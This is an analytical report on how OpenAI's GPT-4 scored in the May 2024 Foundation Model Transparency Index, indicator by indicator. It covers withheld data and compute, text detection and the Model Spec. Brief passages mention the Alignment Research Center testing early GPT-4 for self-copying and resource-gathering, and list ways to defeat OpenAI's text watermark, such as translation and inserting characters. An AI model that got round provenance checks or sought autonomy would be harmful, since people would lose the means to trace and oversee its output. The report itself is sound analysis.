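# OpenAI's GPT-4 Report for the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

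## How the report was made and what OpenAI contributed

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100 in the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their main model. This was up from 48 in the first edition in October 2023. OpenAI gained the extra point with a two-sentence statement about whether it could recognize text written by GPT-4. The Decoder's article *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* listed OpenAI among the developers that improved only slightly.

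GPT-4 is a foundation model, meaning a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use or adapt for many tasks. OpenAI released it in March 2023. It takes text and images as input and produces text. Customers reached it through the paid ChatGPT Plus service and OpenAI's programming interface (API).

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Index with researchers from other universities. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) wrote that social media companies had hidden how they moderated content and shared user data, and that harm had followed. They thought foundation model developers were heading the same way, and they built the Index in the hope that a public score would push developers to disclose more. They modeled it on the composite indexes used in the social sciences, such as the United Nations' Human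 Development Index, which combine many measurements into one number.

The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-two are "upstream" and concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing. Another 33 concern the model itself, and the remaining 35 are "downstream" and concern its distribution and use. A developer earns a point by disclosing the information, whether or not the practice it describes is a good one.

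### From searching to asking

In 2023 the researchers searched each company's public documents themselves, following a fixed protocol, and decided for each indicator whether the information was there. They showed the companies their scores before publication. All ten companies replied, and eight contested some scores. Bommasani and colleagues used only public information so that anyone could repeat the work, but this made a zero ambiguous. It might mean that the company had kept the information secret, or that the researchers had missed it on an obscure web page.

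For the May 2024 edition, CRFM kept the same 100 indicators but had developers supply the information themselves. Between December 2023 and January 2024, it asked 19 developers for reports addressing each indicator for their main models, and 14 agreed. Stanford CRFM, in *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), called this the major change in its process. It hoped the reports would give companies a template for disclosing such information regularly.

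Two researchers then scored each report separately. They agreed on 85.3% of the decisions and had to reconcile the rest. That seems a decent rate for questions that depend on interpreting words like "clear" and "meaningful", but it also suggests that a one-point change in a developer's total is not very reliable. Developers could then rebut their scores, and each finally validated its report and approved the text for release. CRFM published the edition on May 21, 2024, and SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024).

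CRFM also had a rule that an indicator scores zero if the developer does not address it. This follows from the new method, since the developer now has to supply the answer. The rule is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 report.

### Reading an entry

The GPT-4 report, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), has 100 entries in the same format. Each gives the indicator's name, score and question, followed by five fields. The entry below is for "External model access protocol", which concerns how outsiders such as researchers can apply to use the model.

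| Part of the entry | Purpose | Content in this entry |
|---|---|---|
| Score | One point or none | 1 |
| Question | What the indicator asks | Whether OpenAI discloses a protocol for granting outsiders access |
| Disclosure | The developer's own statement | "Not disclosed" |
| Note | CRFM's conditions for the point | The developer must disclose where to apply, the selection criteria and a reasonable time for a decision |
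| References | Documents behind the score | A copy of OpenAI's researcher access form, archived in July 2023 |
| Justification | CRFM's reasons for the score | The program is clear, with some discussion of criteria and a decision in four to six weeks |
| New disclosure? | Whether the information first became public through this edition | No |

"Not disclosed" in the Disclosure row means only that the field contains no statement from OpenAI. OpenAI had put the protocol on its website, but a reader who looked only at that row would conclude that OpenAI had kept it secret. The same phrase appears in other empty fields, under References in an entry where CRFM names the documents in its Justification, and under Justification in an entry that earned its point.

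The Disclosure field has those words in 99 of the 100 entries. Of these, 51 scored zero and 48 scored one.

In the 48 entries that earned a point this way, the argument for the point is CRFM's. The Justifications refer to OpenAI in the third person. Where OpenAI's own words appear, CRFM has quoted them from documents that OpenAI wrote for other purposes. A count of the references shows which documents:

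- 27 entries cite the technical report, OpenAI's March 2023 paper on GPT-4, or the system card published with it, which is OpenAI's account of risks and safety work.
- 17 entries cite archived copies of OpenAI's web pages and forms. The copies date from July 17 to September 13, 2023, and 14 of the 17 entries rely on copies from September. One of the 17 also cites the technical report.
- Four entries cite only live web pages, and one has no link at all.

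Almost all the evidence predates the first edition, and the scores are consistent with that. In October 2023 Bommasani and colleagues broke their results down into 13 areas, and GPT-4 scored 57% in distribution, or four of seven indicators. Sorting the May 2024 entries into the same areas gives five of seven for distribution and the same percentages as before in the other twelve. The simplest explanation is that CRFM carried its 2023 findings forward and added one point. This also means that the May 2024 report mostly describes OpenAI's policies as of September 2023.

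If CRFM had applied the rule on silence to the Disclosure fields as printed, GPT-4 would have scored 1. CRFM instead used the 2023 method and gave credit for what it could find in public. There is a fair case for this, because OpenAI had published the technical report, and a score of 1 would have reflected OpenAI's willingness to fill in a form more than what the public could learn about GPT-4. But GPT-4's score of 49 was therefore produced differently from the score of a company that wrote its own answers, and readers can't tell this from the totals alone.

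Stanford CRFM's list of the 14 reports, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024), describes them as documents that companies submitted and CRFM consolidated. Neither the list nor the GPT-4 report describes what OpenAI sent, so neither connects the 48 points to anything OpenAI wrote for this edition. OpenAI's documented role is limited to taking part, approving the final text, and making one statement.

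OpenAI disclosed little new information compared with the other developers. Stanford CRFM found that companies disclosed information that was not public before the edition began on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Since OpenAI accounts for only one, the other 13 companies must have averaged nearly 18. At least four companies gave new information about the computing, energy or synthetic data behind their models. OpenAI had declined to give details on these subjects, citing competition and safety. CRFM also reported that all 14 companies had disclosed something new, which in OpenAI's case was the single entry on detecting machine-written text.

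### The one new statement

The indicator "Detection of machine-generated content" measures whether the developer discloses any mechanism for detecting its model's output. OpenAI answered that it had released a classifier to distinguish human-written from AI-written text, but had taken it down because it was not accurate enough. OpenAI added that its commitments covered audio and visual content for now, and that "this implies lack of ability to detect GPT-4 generated content".

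An admission of this kind earns the point because the Index scores disclosure. In its Note, Stanford CRFM awards the point for any disclosed mechanism, and also "if the developer reports that it has no such mechanism". Customers can plan around the lack of a detector only if they know about it. CRFM set similar terms for several other indicators. For example, a developer gets the point on labor protections if it reports that it does not protect its data workers, and the point on redress if it reports that users have no way to seek redress for harm. GPT-4 scored zero on redress, but if OpenAI had no redress mechanism, it could have earned the point by saying so.

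OpenAI had announced the classifier on January 31, 2023, before GPT-4 came out, as a tool for recognizing text from a variety of AI providers. It caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, according to *AI Correction* (2023), a news report on its withdrawal. It was more accurate on texts longer than 1,000 characters.

At those two rates, if a teacher ran 1,000 essays through the tool and 100 were AI-written, it would flag 26 of the 100 and 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About three-quarters of the students accused would have done their own work.

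OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy in a notice added to the original announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The entry in the GPT-4 report cites that page, so the withdrawal was public well before the edition began. The entry's new information is the inference OpenAI drew from the withdrawal about GPT-4.

That inference is weak, because a company can make no commitment about text and still be able to detect it. In the same notice, OpenAI wrote that it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text" (provenance means where a piece of content came from). The statement in the GPT-4 report omits this research.

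In August 2024, less than three months after the report appeared, the research made the news when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had an unreleased tool for catching students who cheat with ChatGPT. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, a post on his software blog, pointed out that the story was about watermarking, or hiding a pattern in generated text to identify the model it came from. A language model usually has several plausible next words to choose from. A typical watermark uses a secret rule to shift those choices, too slightly for a reader to notice, and a detector uses the same rule to check for the shift. Willison wrote that OpenAI had had working prototypes for a couple of years. He also quoted the Journal on a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide favored a detection tool by four to one.

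OpenAI responded on August 4 by updating its May post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It wrote that it had researched classifiers, watermarking and metadata for text, but had put audio and visual content first because people widely consider these the greater risk. The update confirmed that the watermark detector existed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). The detector worked well after small changes such as paraphrasing, but badly when someone translated the text, had another AI model rewrite it, or inserted special characters between the words and then removed them. OpenAI called getting around it "trivial" and worried that it might be unfair to some groups, such as non-native speakers.

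The statement in the GPT-4 report was probably accurate for GPT-4 as customers used it. A watermark detector can find a pattern only if the text contains one, and OpenAI had not shipped the watermarking feature. The withdrawn classifier was no substitute. On this reading, OpenAI had no working way to detect GPT-4's text in public use, so the point stands.

The word "ability" is a problem because, by the Journal's account, OpenAI had already held a working prototype for a year or more when it made the statement. It lacked a deployed detector partly because it had chosen not to deploy one. Someone who read the GPT-4 report in May 2024 would have concluded that OpenAI had tried detection, failed and moved on to sound and images. OpenAI may have had good reasons to hold the tool back, given how easily people could defeat it, but this was the kind of choice it could have disclosed in a transparency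 report. CRFM left the Justification for this entry empty, so the report has no sign that anyone tested the claim. If OpenAI had described the prototype and its weaknesses, it would have met the same condition and earned the same single point.

OpenAI has since changed its position on text. Its post *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) covered marking AI-generated images when it was published in May. OpenAI updated the post in July to cover audio, and again on October 5 to extend the work to text in the European Union, where the EU AI Act requires it.

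## What OpenAI withheld about data, labor, computing and design

GPT-4 earned 7 of the 32 upstream points and 3 of the 6 points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and the kinds of input it takes. OpenAI deliberately withheld much of the rest, citing competition and safety in one sentence of its technical report. Those are fair reasons to withhold some information, such as the amount of computing, but they hardly apply to carbon emissions.

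| Subdomain | Score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 of 10 | A filter for erotic text; data curation |
| Labor | 1 of 7 | Protections for annotators |
| Data access | 0 of 2 | Nothing |
| Computing | 1 of 7 | Microsoft Azure as hardware owner |
| Methods | 2 of 4 | The stages of training and their purposes |
| Data mitigations | 1 of 2 | Steps to protect privacy |
| Basic model facts | 3 of 6 | Input types; output types; a central document |

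### What the ten points required

To earn the points for basic facts, OpenAI only had to state the model's input and output types and put the key information in one place.

To earn the methods points, OpenAI had to describe its training stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model first learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Human trainers then wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate the samples, and used the rankings to build a second model whose scores served as a reward in further training. A GPT-4 classifier provided an additional reward by checking answers against written rules, for example on whether a refusal was evasive. This is a decent outline of methods that were mostly public already, but it omits how much data or computing each stage took.

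OpenAI's point for filtering harmful data is based on one paragraph. OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find documents that probably contained "inappropriate erotic content", and removed them before training. It didn't say how many it removed or how often the filter was wrong, but the indicator doesn't require either. A developer can also earn the point without covering violence or child sexual abuse material, which CRFM gives as examples of harmful content.

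CRFM cited the same part of the system card for data curation, the steps a developer takes to clean, label and organize its data. This point is harder to defend because it required OpenAI to disclose its curation protocols "for all data sources". CRFM gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosing what the sources were, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that the protocols cover all of them. For the text GPT-4 first learned from, OpenAI described only the erotic filter in that part of the card. It gave more detail about the later stages, for which it took prompts from its users' traffic, with their consent, and sorted them by content using its own models and human reviewers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they usually rounded half-points up, which may be what happened here.

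CRFM was stricter about data augmentation, giving a zero because OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it augmented its data. But the same part of the system card mentions model-written prompts and synthetic examples of refusals. It also describes how GPT-4 listed the invented facts in its own answers and rewrote the answers without them, which gave OpenAI pairs to train on. These methods count as augmentation because CRFM's own example of it is adding synthetic data. Swapping the two scores would describe OpenAI's disclosures better and leave the total at 7.

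OpenAI wrote in a footnote that annotators could opt out of unpleasant tasks and had channels for raising objections. It said that those who handled sensitive material had mandated breaks and could view images blurred or in grayscale. However, OpenAI named neither the companies that employed these workers nor the countries they worked in, so outsiders cannot check whether the protections were real.

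CRFM's whole justification for its hardware ownership score is "Microsoft Azure", which is probably the right owner. But Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a developer must name the owner explicitly to get this point, even if it thinks the answer is obvious. In the technical report, OpenAI thanked Azure for supporting the training "with infrastructure design and management" but didn't state who owned the machines.

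### Refusals, vague statements and silence

For 15 of the remaining 28 zeros, CRFM cited OpenAI's sentence about competition and safety. For six, it found a statement that was too vague or incomplete, and for seven, it gave no explanation.

The 15 refusals cover the size, sources, creators, selection and augmentation of the data; everything about computing except the hardware owner; the software frameworks; and the model's components, size and architecture. OpenAI's sentence lists architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, and ends with "or similar". Energy and carbon are not on the list, so CRFM must have counted them as similar, and it was probably right to do so. Kahn (2023), a Fortune article based on interviews with the researchers, included the carbon footprint among the details OpenAI was withholding.

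The vague statements are mostly about data and labor. OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-4 on publicly available data and on "data licensed from third-party providers". It didn't name any provider or say how much of the data was licensed, so it got no point for licenses or for partners. It also wrote that its sources "may include publicly available personal information". CRFM gives the point for personal information to any developer that reports having such information in its data, so OpenAI seems to have missed it by writing "may include" instead of "include". OpenAI had also claimed credit for removing personal information "where feasible", which suggests that the data had contained some.

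CRFM also considered OpenAI's account of human labor vague, because it couldn't tell which phases the work belonged to. That seems harsh, because the system card says that people wrote the sample answers and ranked the outputs, and it explains what OpenAI used each for.

The unexplained zeros are for copyright status, steps to keep copyrighted material out, wages, workers' locations, the instructions workers received, and two forms of outside access to the data. OpenAI promised in its footnote "a market wage commensurate with the work they deliver", but without a country or a number, this could mean almost anything. Bommasani and colleagues found that only Stability AI both disclosed using outside data workers and gave their wages. OpenAI published some of the rules it gave its GPT-4 classifier, but not the guidelines it gave people.

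OpenAI disclosed some facts about GPT-4's training data that earned no points in the index. Most of the data was in English, and most of it dated from before September 2021. It included part of the training set of a school mathematics test and, by accident, portions of the BIG-bench benchmark, which OpenAI then left out of its reported results.

### The argument from competition and safety

OpenAI named its two reasons without arguing for them. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, filled in some of the argument in interviews that week, and the system card has more. The case from competition seems to be:

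1. Many companies want to build a model like GPT-4.
2. Details of how OpenAI built it would help them do so sooner.
3. OpenAI would lose more from this than the public would gain from the details.

The case from safety runs:

1. Models like this can cause serious harm, or soon will.
2. The details would help more people build them, or speed up a race in which developers neglect safety.
3. This would add more danger than outside scrutiny would remove.

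Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept GPT-4's details secret mainly because of competition. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview for The Verge, he told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected safety to matter more as models grew more powerful, and he told Kahn much the same.

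The worry about a race did apply in 2023. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that racing could lower safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner. It had asked expert forecasters what would slow the race, and their answers included delaying GPT-4 by another six months and launching it more quietly. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to raise demand for competing products in other countries. This suggests that releasing GPT-4 intensified the race more than publishing its parameter count would have.

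The claim about scrutiny is the most disputed. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. But access to a finished model doesn't provide the information about training data that Schmidt wanted.

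Sutskever also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He was referring to open-sourcing, which gives others the means to run and modify a model. None of the 15 indicators for which OpenAI refused to disclose information requires open-sourcing, so someone could agree with him completely and still think OpenAI should publish its energy use.

### Testing the reasons

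**Model size.** Both reasons apply to some extent. Rivals could learn from a parameter count how large a model they needed and roughly what it cost to run. The count would be less useful to someone planning harm, who would still need the data, the chips and the skill.

CRFM asks for training compute to only one significant figure, but OpenAI's competitive reason for withholding even that is stronger than it looks. OpenAI published a chart of how its models' scores on part of a public coding test rose with training compute, giving the compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. With GPT-4's total, a rival could convert those fractions into actual amounts of compute and see roughly how efficient OpenAI's training was. The safety reason for withholding the figure depends almost entirely on the race among AI developers.

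The case for withholding carbon emissions is poor. To work out the compute from the emissions, a rival would have to know how the electricity was generated and how efficient the chips were. A rounded figure would reveal little, and it's hard to see how it would make anyone less safe. For wider environmental effects, CRFM asks only for a meaningful discussion, even if incomplete, so a few paragraphs on the water used for cooling might have been enough.

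Choosing data sources is a large part of making a good model, and a list of licensors would show rivals whom to approach for data. Sutskever described this as "training data is technology". The safety reason for withholding the sources is weak, because naming a newspaper archive doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

The risk of lawsuits is another possible reason for secrecy about data, though OpenAI's sentence leaves it out. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability played a part, Sutskever answered with the remark about technology. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the training data.

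Developers were more open with CRFM about why they withheld information. Bommasani and colleagues reported that some withheld data because of legal exposure and details of their models to protect trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or found it too much trouble to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on releasing it. Some depended on an outside company, such as a computing provider that had the energy figures. Bommasani and colleagues don't say which companies gave which reasons. Dependence on an outside company could apply to OpenAI, which trained on Azure, but OpenAI never gave that explanation.

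OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it planned to share more of the details privately with third parties who could advise it on what to publish. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone and independent third parties should have a larger role. The Index gives no credit for private disclosure, so even a full briefing to a regulator would not have raised OpenAI's score.

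### The comparison with Writer

Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, gave CRFM the kind of figures OpenAI refused to give. Writer trained its model Palmyra-X on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days. By its account, the training took 8.2 × 10²³ operations, used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 207 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

Publishing the figures also lets others check them, which nobody can do for GPT-4. Writer reported a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days comes to about 1.8 million. The energy figure fits the larger total better, at around 450 watts per chip, so 910,000 is probably a mistake.

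One could reply that Writer had much less to lose than OpenAI, since few companies were trying to copy Palmyra-X, while OpenAI's competitors were trying to match GPT-4. The scores offer some support for this. Six companies disclosed new information about the amount of compute they had used, but Google's overall computing score did not change between the two editions, and Anthropic and Meta each gained only one point.

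I think the reply justifies less than OpenAI withheld.

The competition argument justifies withholding the compute figure and the hardware, at least for a while, but not the carbon figure. It also weakens with time, and GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, 21 months before CRFM published the report. Secrecy at the leading company also does harm because other companies follow its example. Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the Index, said in The Stanford Daily's *The price of competition* that OpenAI's lack of transparency had contributed to a wider shift in the industry.

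### What has become known since

The research group Epoch AI estimates from scattered public information that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 25 times Writer's total. If energy use and emissions per operation matched Writer's, the training would have used about 20,000 megawatt-hours and emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The real figures could be very different if OpenAI's chips or power supply differed from Writer's.

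Lawsuits have revealed more about the training data of OpenAI's earlier models than about GPT-4's. Filings unsealed in May 2024 in the Authors Guild's copyright case showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said that it last used them in 2021 and that the models behind ChatGPT in May 2024 did not depend on them, which would mean that the filings don't cover GPT-4's data.

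California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including GPT-4. The required topics correspond to six of the eight data indicators on which GPT-4 scored zero: size, sources, synthetic data, copyright, licenses and personal information. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company could probably comply without publishing the breakdown that CRFM wants.

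The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they have until August 2027 to do so for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4. Developers must document training compute and energy use too, but that information goes to regulators on request and is not made public.

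## What the report shows about risks, usage policies and effects

OpenAI disclosed more about how GPT-4 behaved than about how it built the model. It earned 39 of the 62 points for GPT-4's abilities, risks, distribution and use, mostly for descriptions it had already written in the system card or for customers. It lost points mainly for not giving outsiders the data or access they needed to check those descriptions, and for not disclosing who used GPT-4 and with what results.

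| Subdomain | Score | What earned no point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 of 5 | |
| Limitations | 2 of 3 | Clear examples |
| Risks | 4 of 7 | Rigorous measurements |
| Mitigations | 3 of 5 | Test data; outside tests of the safety training |
| Trustworthiness | 1 of 2 | Data behind the one test |
| Inference | 0 of 2 | Time and computing needed to run the model |
| Model access | 2 of 3 | The weights, or the numbers that make up the trained model |
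| Distribution | 5 of 7 | How OpenAI decided to release GPT-4; a license |
| Usage policy | 4 of 5 | Reasons given to sanctioned users |
| Model behavior policy | 2 of 3 | Enforcement |
| User data protection | 2 of 3 | How outsiders can get usage data |
| Feedback | 1 of 3 | Summaries of user feedback and government inquiries |
| Effects | 1 of 7 | Applications, sectors, people, usage, countries, redress |
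| User interface, model updates, documentation | 7 of 7 | |

### Measuring the risks

The Index covers both harm from ordinary use, such as biased or toxic answers, and intentional harm, such as fraud or a cyberattack. It uses five criteria and scores two of them, measurement and reproducibility, separately for each kind of harm.

| What the Index asks for | Score | CRFM's evidence |
|---|---|---|
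| A description of the risks | 1 of 1 | The system card covers attack planning, hate speech, bias and insecure code |
| Examples that a layperson can follow | 1 of 1 | Examples in the system card |
| Precise measurements, published by the time of release | 0 of 2 | A chart and an appendix, neither rigorous enough |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the measurements | 1 of 2 | Prompts for intentional harm only |
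| Tests by a third party, with public results | 1 of 1 | Tests by the Alignment Research Center |

For unintentional harm, Stanford CRFM looked at a chart of how GPT-4 handled sensitive content. OpenAI said almost nothing about the prompts behind the chart's figures beyond giving "regulated medical advice" as an example. CRFM therefore gave zeros for rigor and reproducibility.

OpenAI's technical report included one better piece of evidence, a test of GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is a public set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. CRFM accepts standard tests like this one but asks for evaluations of multiple risks, so a single toxicity figure probably wasn't enough.

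For intentional harm, CRFM cited an appendix of the system card and called it "neither quantitative nor sufficiently rigorous". It then awarded the point for reproducibility based on the same appendix, because OpenAI had printed the prompts.

These two scores can be consistent, because a test can be easy to repeat and still measure very little. Anyone could type a few printed prompts into GPT-4. But CRFM also requires enough detail to resolve any discrepancy between an outsider's results and the developer's. The appendix has no score to compare against, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an outsider who got a safer answer than the printed one couldn't tell whether OpenAI had overstated the risk. A zero would have fit this condition better than the point OpenAI received for publishing prompts without figures. OpenAI received no point where it published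 figures but left out the prompts.

GPT-4 received a point for third-party testing, but the testing was narrow. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of the model could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The center did not test the final version and could not fine-tune the model for the task. Its results have little bearing on bias, fraud or disinformation.

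Other developers also described risks more often than they measured them. Bommasani and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five measured unintentional harm rigorously and four measured intentional harm. But the group behind StarCoder, a model for writing code, earned all seven risk points, after earning none for a different model in 2023.

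CRFM also gave GPT-4 a zero for release decisions. OpenAI had said that about 50 outside experts tested the model before release and that the launch balanced risks against benefits, but it hadn't explained how it decided the balance was good enough. The zero was probably out of date, because in December 2023 OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, which set risk levels above which it would not deploy a model. CRFM accepts a company-wide protocol for this indicator, so OpenAI could have cited the framework in its report.

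### Testing the safety training

Mitigations are changes to a model that make its risks less likely or less severe. OpenAI described GPT-4's main mitigations, training on human rankings and a reward for following written rules, and showed examples of their results. In these examples, the finished model refused to help with a bomb or a dangerous chemical. CRFM lists a question about finding cheap cigarettes as a third disallowed request, but OpenAI included it as an example of a harmless request that the earlier model refused and the finished model answered.

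OpenAI also earned the point for measuring its mitigations. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. For this point, CRFM cited the third section of the system card, which contains the chart CRFM had found too vague as a measure of unintentional harm. Both indicators require "precise quantifications", so the two scores are hard to reconcile. They could be defended on the grounds that unknown prompts matter less when two models are compared on the same ones, but the comparison still depends on which prompts OpenAI chose.

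Outsiders could not repeat these tests without the data, and they couldn't run equivalent ones. Testers measure the effect of safety training by giving the model the same prompts before and after the training and comparing the answers. OpenAI sold access only to the trained version and kept the earlier one, which it called GPT-4-early, for itself and the testers it invited. Researchers with an ordinary account could find prompts that got past the safeguards, but they couldn't tell how much the training had reduced the danger.

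OpenAI had a good reason to keep GPT-4-early off its API, since that version gave more dangerous answers. But the indicator covers only whether third parties can test the mitigations, so supervised access for vetted researchers might have been enough.

### Capabilities, limitations and reliability

OpenAI earned all five points for capabilities. It described and demonstrated GPT-4's abilities on its product page and reported results on public benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Contractors ran some of the school exams, and the legal software company Casetext worked with Stanford's CodeX center on the bar exam. Developers averaged 89% on capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies have their own reasons to publish this information, since it makes a model more appealing to customers.

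OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 invented facts, could handle only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. CRFM gave a second point because anyone with API access could test for such limitations, but withheld the third because OpenAI hadn't clearly demonstrated them.

The trustworthiness point is for calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. CRFM gave a zero for reproducibility because it found no information on the data, but OpenAI had written that it used a subset of MMLU, without specifying which questions. The zero is still reasonable because outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's most striking finding, that GPT-4 was well calibrated before the training on human feedback and much worse afterward. They had no access to the earlier model.

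OpenAI published nothing on how long GPT-4 took, or how much computing it used, to complete a specified task on specified hardware.

### The rules for users and the model

A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model. OpenAI published a list of countries where it offered its services, a list of forbidden uses, and extra requirements for certain other uses. It also explained that it enforced the policy with automated classifiers, which looked for content that might break the rules, and human reviewers, who checked that the classifiers were working. OpenAI warned or temporarily suspended users who repeatedly broke the rules, and banned them in severe cases.

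At least in ChatGPT, users could appeal through the interface after a clear violation. But CRFM found no information on whether OpenAI told sanctioned users why it had acted. Appealing is much harder for users who don't know which rule they allegedly broke. Here too, OpenAI would have earned the point if it had disclosed that it gave no reasons.

A model behavior policy covers what the model itself may do. OpenAI had published guidelines for ChatGPT's behavior and many examples of requests that GPT-4 should refuse. It earned a second point for explaining how this policy fits with its usage policy, based on one sentence about filtering erotic content from the training data and teaching the model to refuse some requests.

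OpenAI did not receive the point for enforcing the behavior policy. CRFM wrote that OpenAI hadn't explained how it turned the policy into refusals, or how it changed later versions when problems came up. The first criticism seems harsh, because OpenAI had described the classifier that rewarded GPT-4 for following written rules and had published some of those rules. The second is fair, because a customer who found GPT-4 breaking a rule couldn't know what OpenAI would do about it.

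### What the Model Spec added

OpenAI published a much fuller behavior policy on May 8, 2024, 13 days before CRFM released the GPT-4 report, but the report doesn't cite it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) divides the policy into broad objectives, such as benefiting humanity; rules, such as protecting people's privacy; and default behaviors, such as asking questions when a request is unclear.

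The draft explains the relation between the two policies better than the sentence CRFM credited. In one example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. A thief could pose as the owner, but OpenAI classed that as misuse by the person rather than bad behavior by the model. It left such cases to its usage policy, which lets it act against the person's account.

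The first draft of the Model Spec only began to address enforcement. OpenAI planned to give it as guidelines to the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. OpenAI revised the document in February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the new version was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, and OpenAI began testing how well its models complied. Such tests are close to what CRFM asked for, though earning the point also requires explaining what happens when a model fails them.

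OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior" and explains which instructions take priority and which rules users can't change.

The latest revision came on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a version built around five values. A model should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest about what it knows and does, help people decide for themselves, and take care with those its work affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what a person wants, and dropped much of its detailed advice on style.

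The new structure may make the change look larger than it is. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

*OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news story from 凤凰网 based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully follow the revised Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. The Spec therefore describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and customers need test results to learn how often a model falls short.

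### Who used GPT-4 and what happened

GPT-4 received its only point for effects for monitoring. CRFM based it on the passage about classifiers, reviewers, warnings and bans, which also earned the point for enforcing the usage policy. The passage explains how OpenAI watched for misuse but gives no figures on what it found.

OpenAI published no figures on how many applications depended on GPT-4, how many people they affected, or which industries and countries they served. It also gave no usage statistics, which could have covered the main kinds of harm, and described no way for users to seek redress.

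This was normal for the industry. None of the 14 developers scored any points on market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geography, and the average score for the whole subdomain was 15%. Bommasani and colleagues explained that developers often don't know how people use their models because the companies that build products on them don't share that information.

That excuse is weaker for OpenAI than for a developer whose model people download and run themselves. OpenAI ran ChatGPT and the API itself, and says it looked for anomalies in API traffic. It could have counted accounts and estimated their countries. It would have had more trouble counting the people who used GPT-4 through other companies' products, or sorting those products by industry.

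OpenAI has since published some of this information for ChatGPT. In a 2025 study of how people use the service, it reported about 700 million weekly users that July and classified a sample of messages by topic and by whether they concerned work. The study would probably earn the point for usage reports, because CRFM accepts even a vague or incomplete summary of usage statistics. The point for affected individuals is less certain, because the study covered consumer accounts but not products built on the API. It also grouped countries by income instead of giving the country-level figures CRFM asks for, and it did not sort applications by market sector.

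These figures don't supply the information missing from the GPT-4 report, since ChatGPT ran mostly on newer models by mid-2025. The study also didn't measure harm. For example, a count of messages about health doesn't show how many people followed bad medical advice.

OpenAI also publishes half-yearly counts of government requests for user data. The counts would probably earn the feedback point for government inquiries, because CRFM accepts a summary limited to user data, but they don't cover the other inquiries CRFM mentions, such as requests to ban content or questions about business practices. The GPT-4 report has no summary of user feedback either, although OpenAI had a form for collecting it.

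Outside researchers could have filled some of these gaps if they had been able to access usage data. OpenAI earned two points for explaining how it stored, used and shared this data, but CRFM found no procedure for researchers to request it.

### GPT-4's retirement

In May 2024, anyone with a suitable API account could send prompts to GPT-4 and study its answers. This is called black-box access because users see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. GPT-4 earned one point for this access and another because the access let third parties test the model's limitations.

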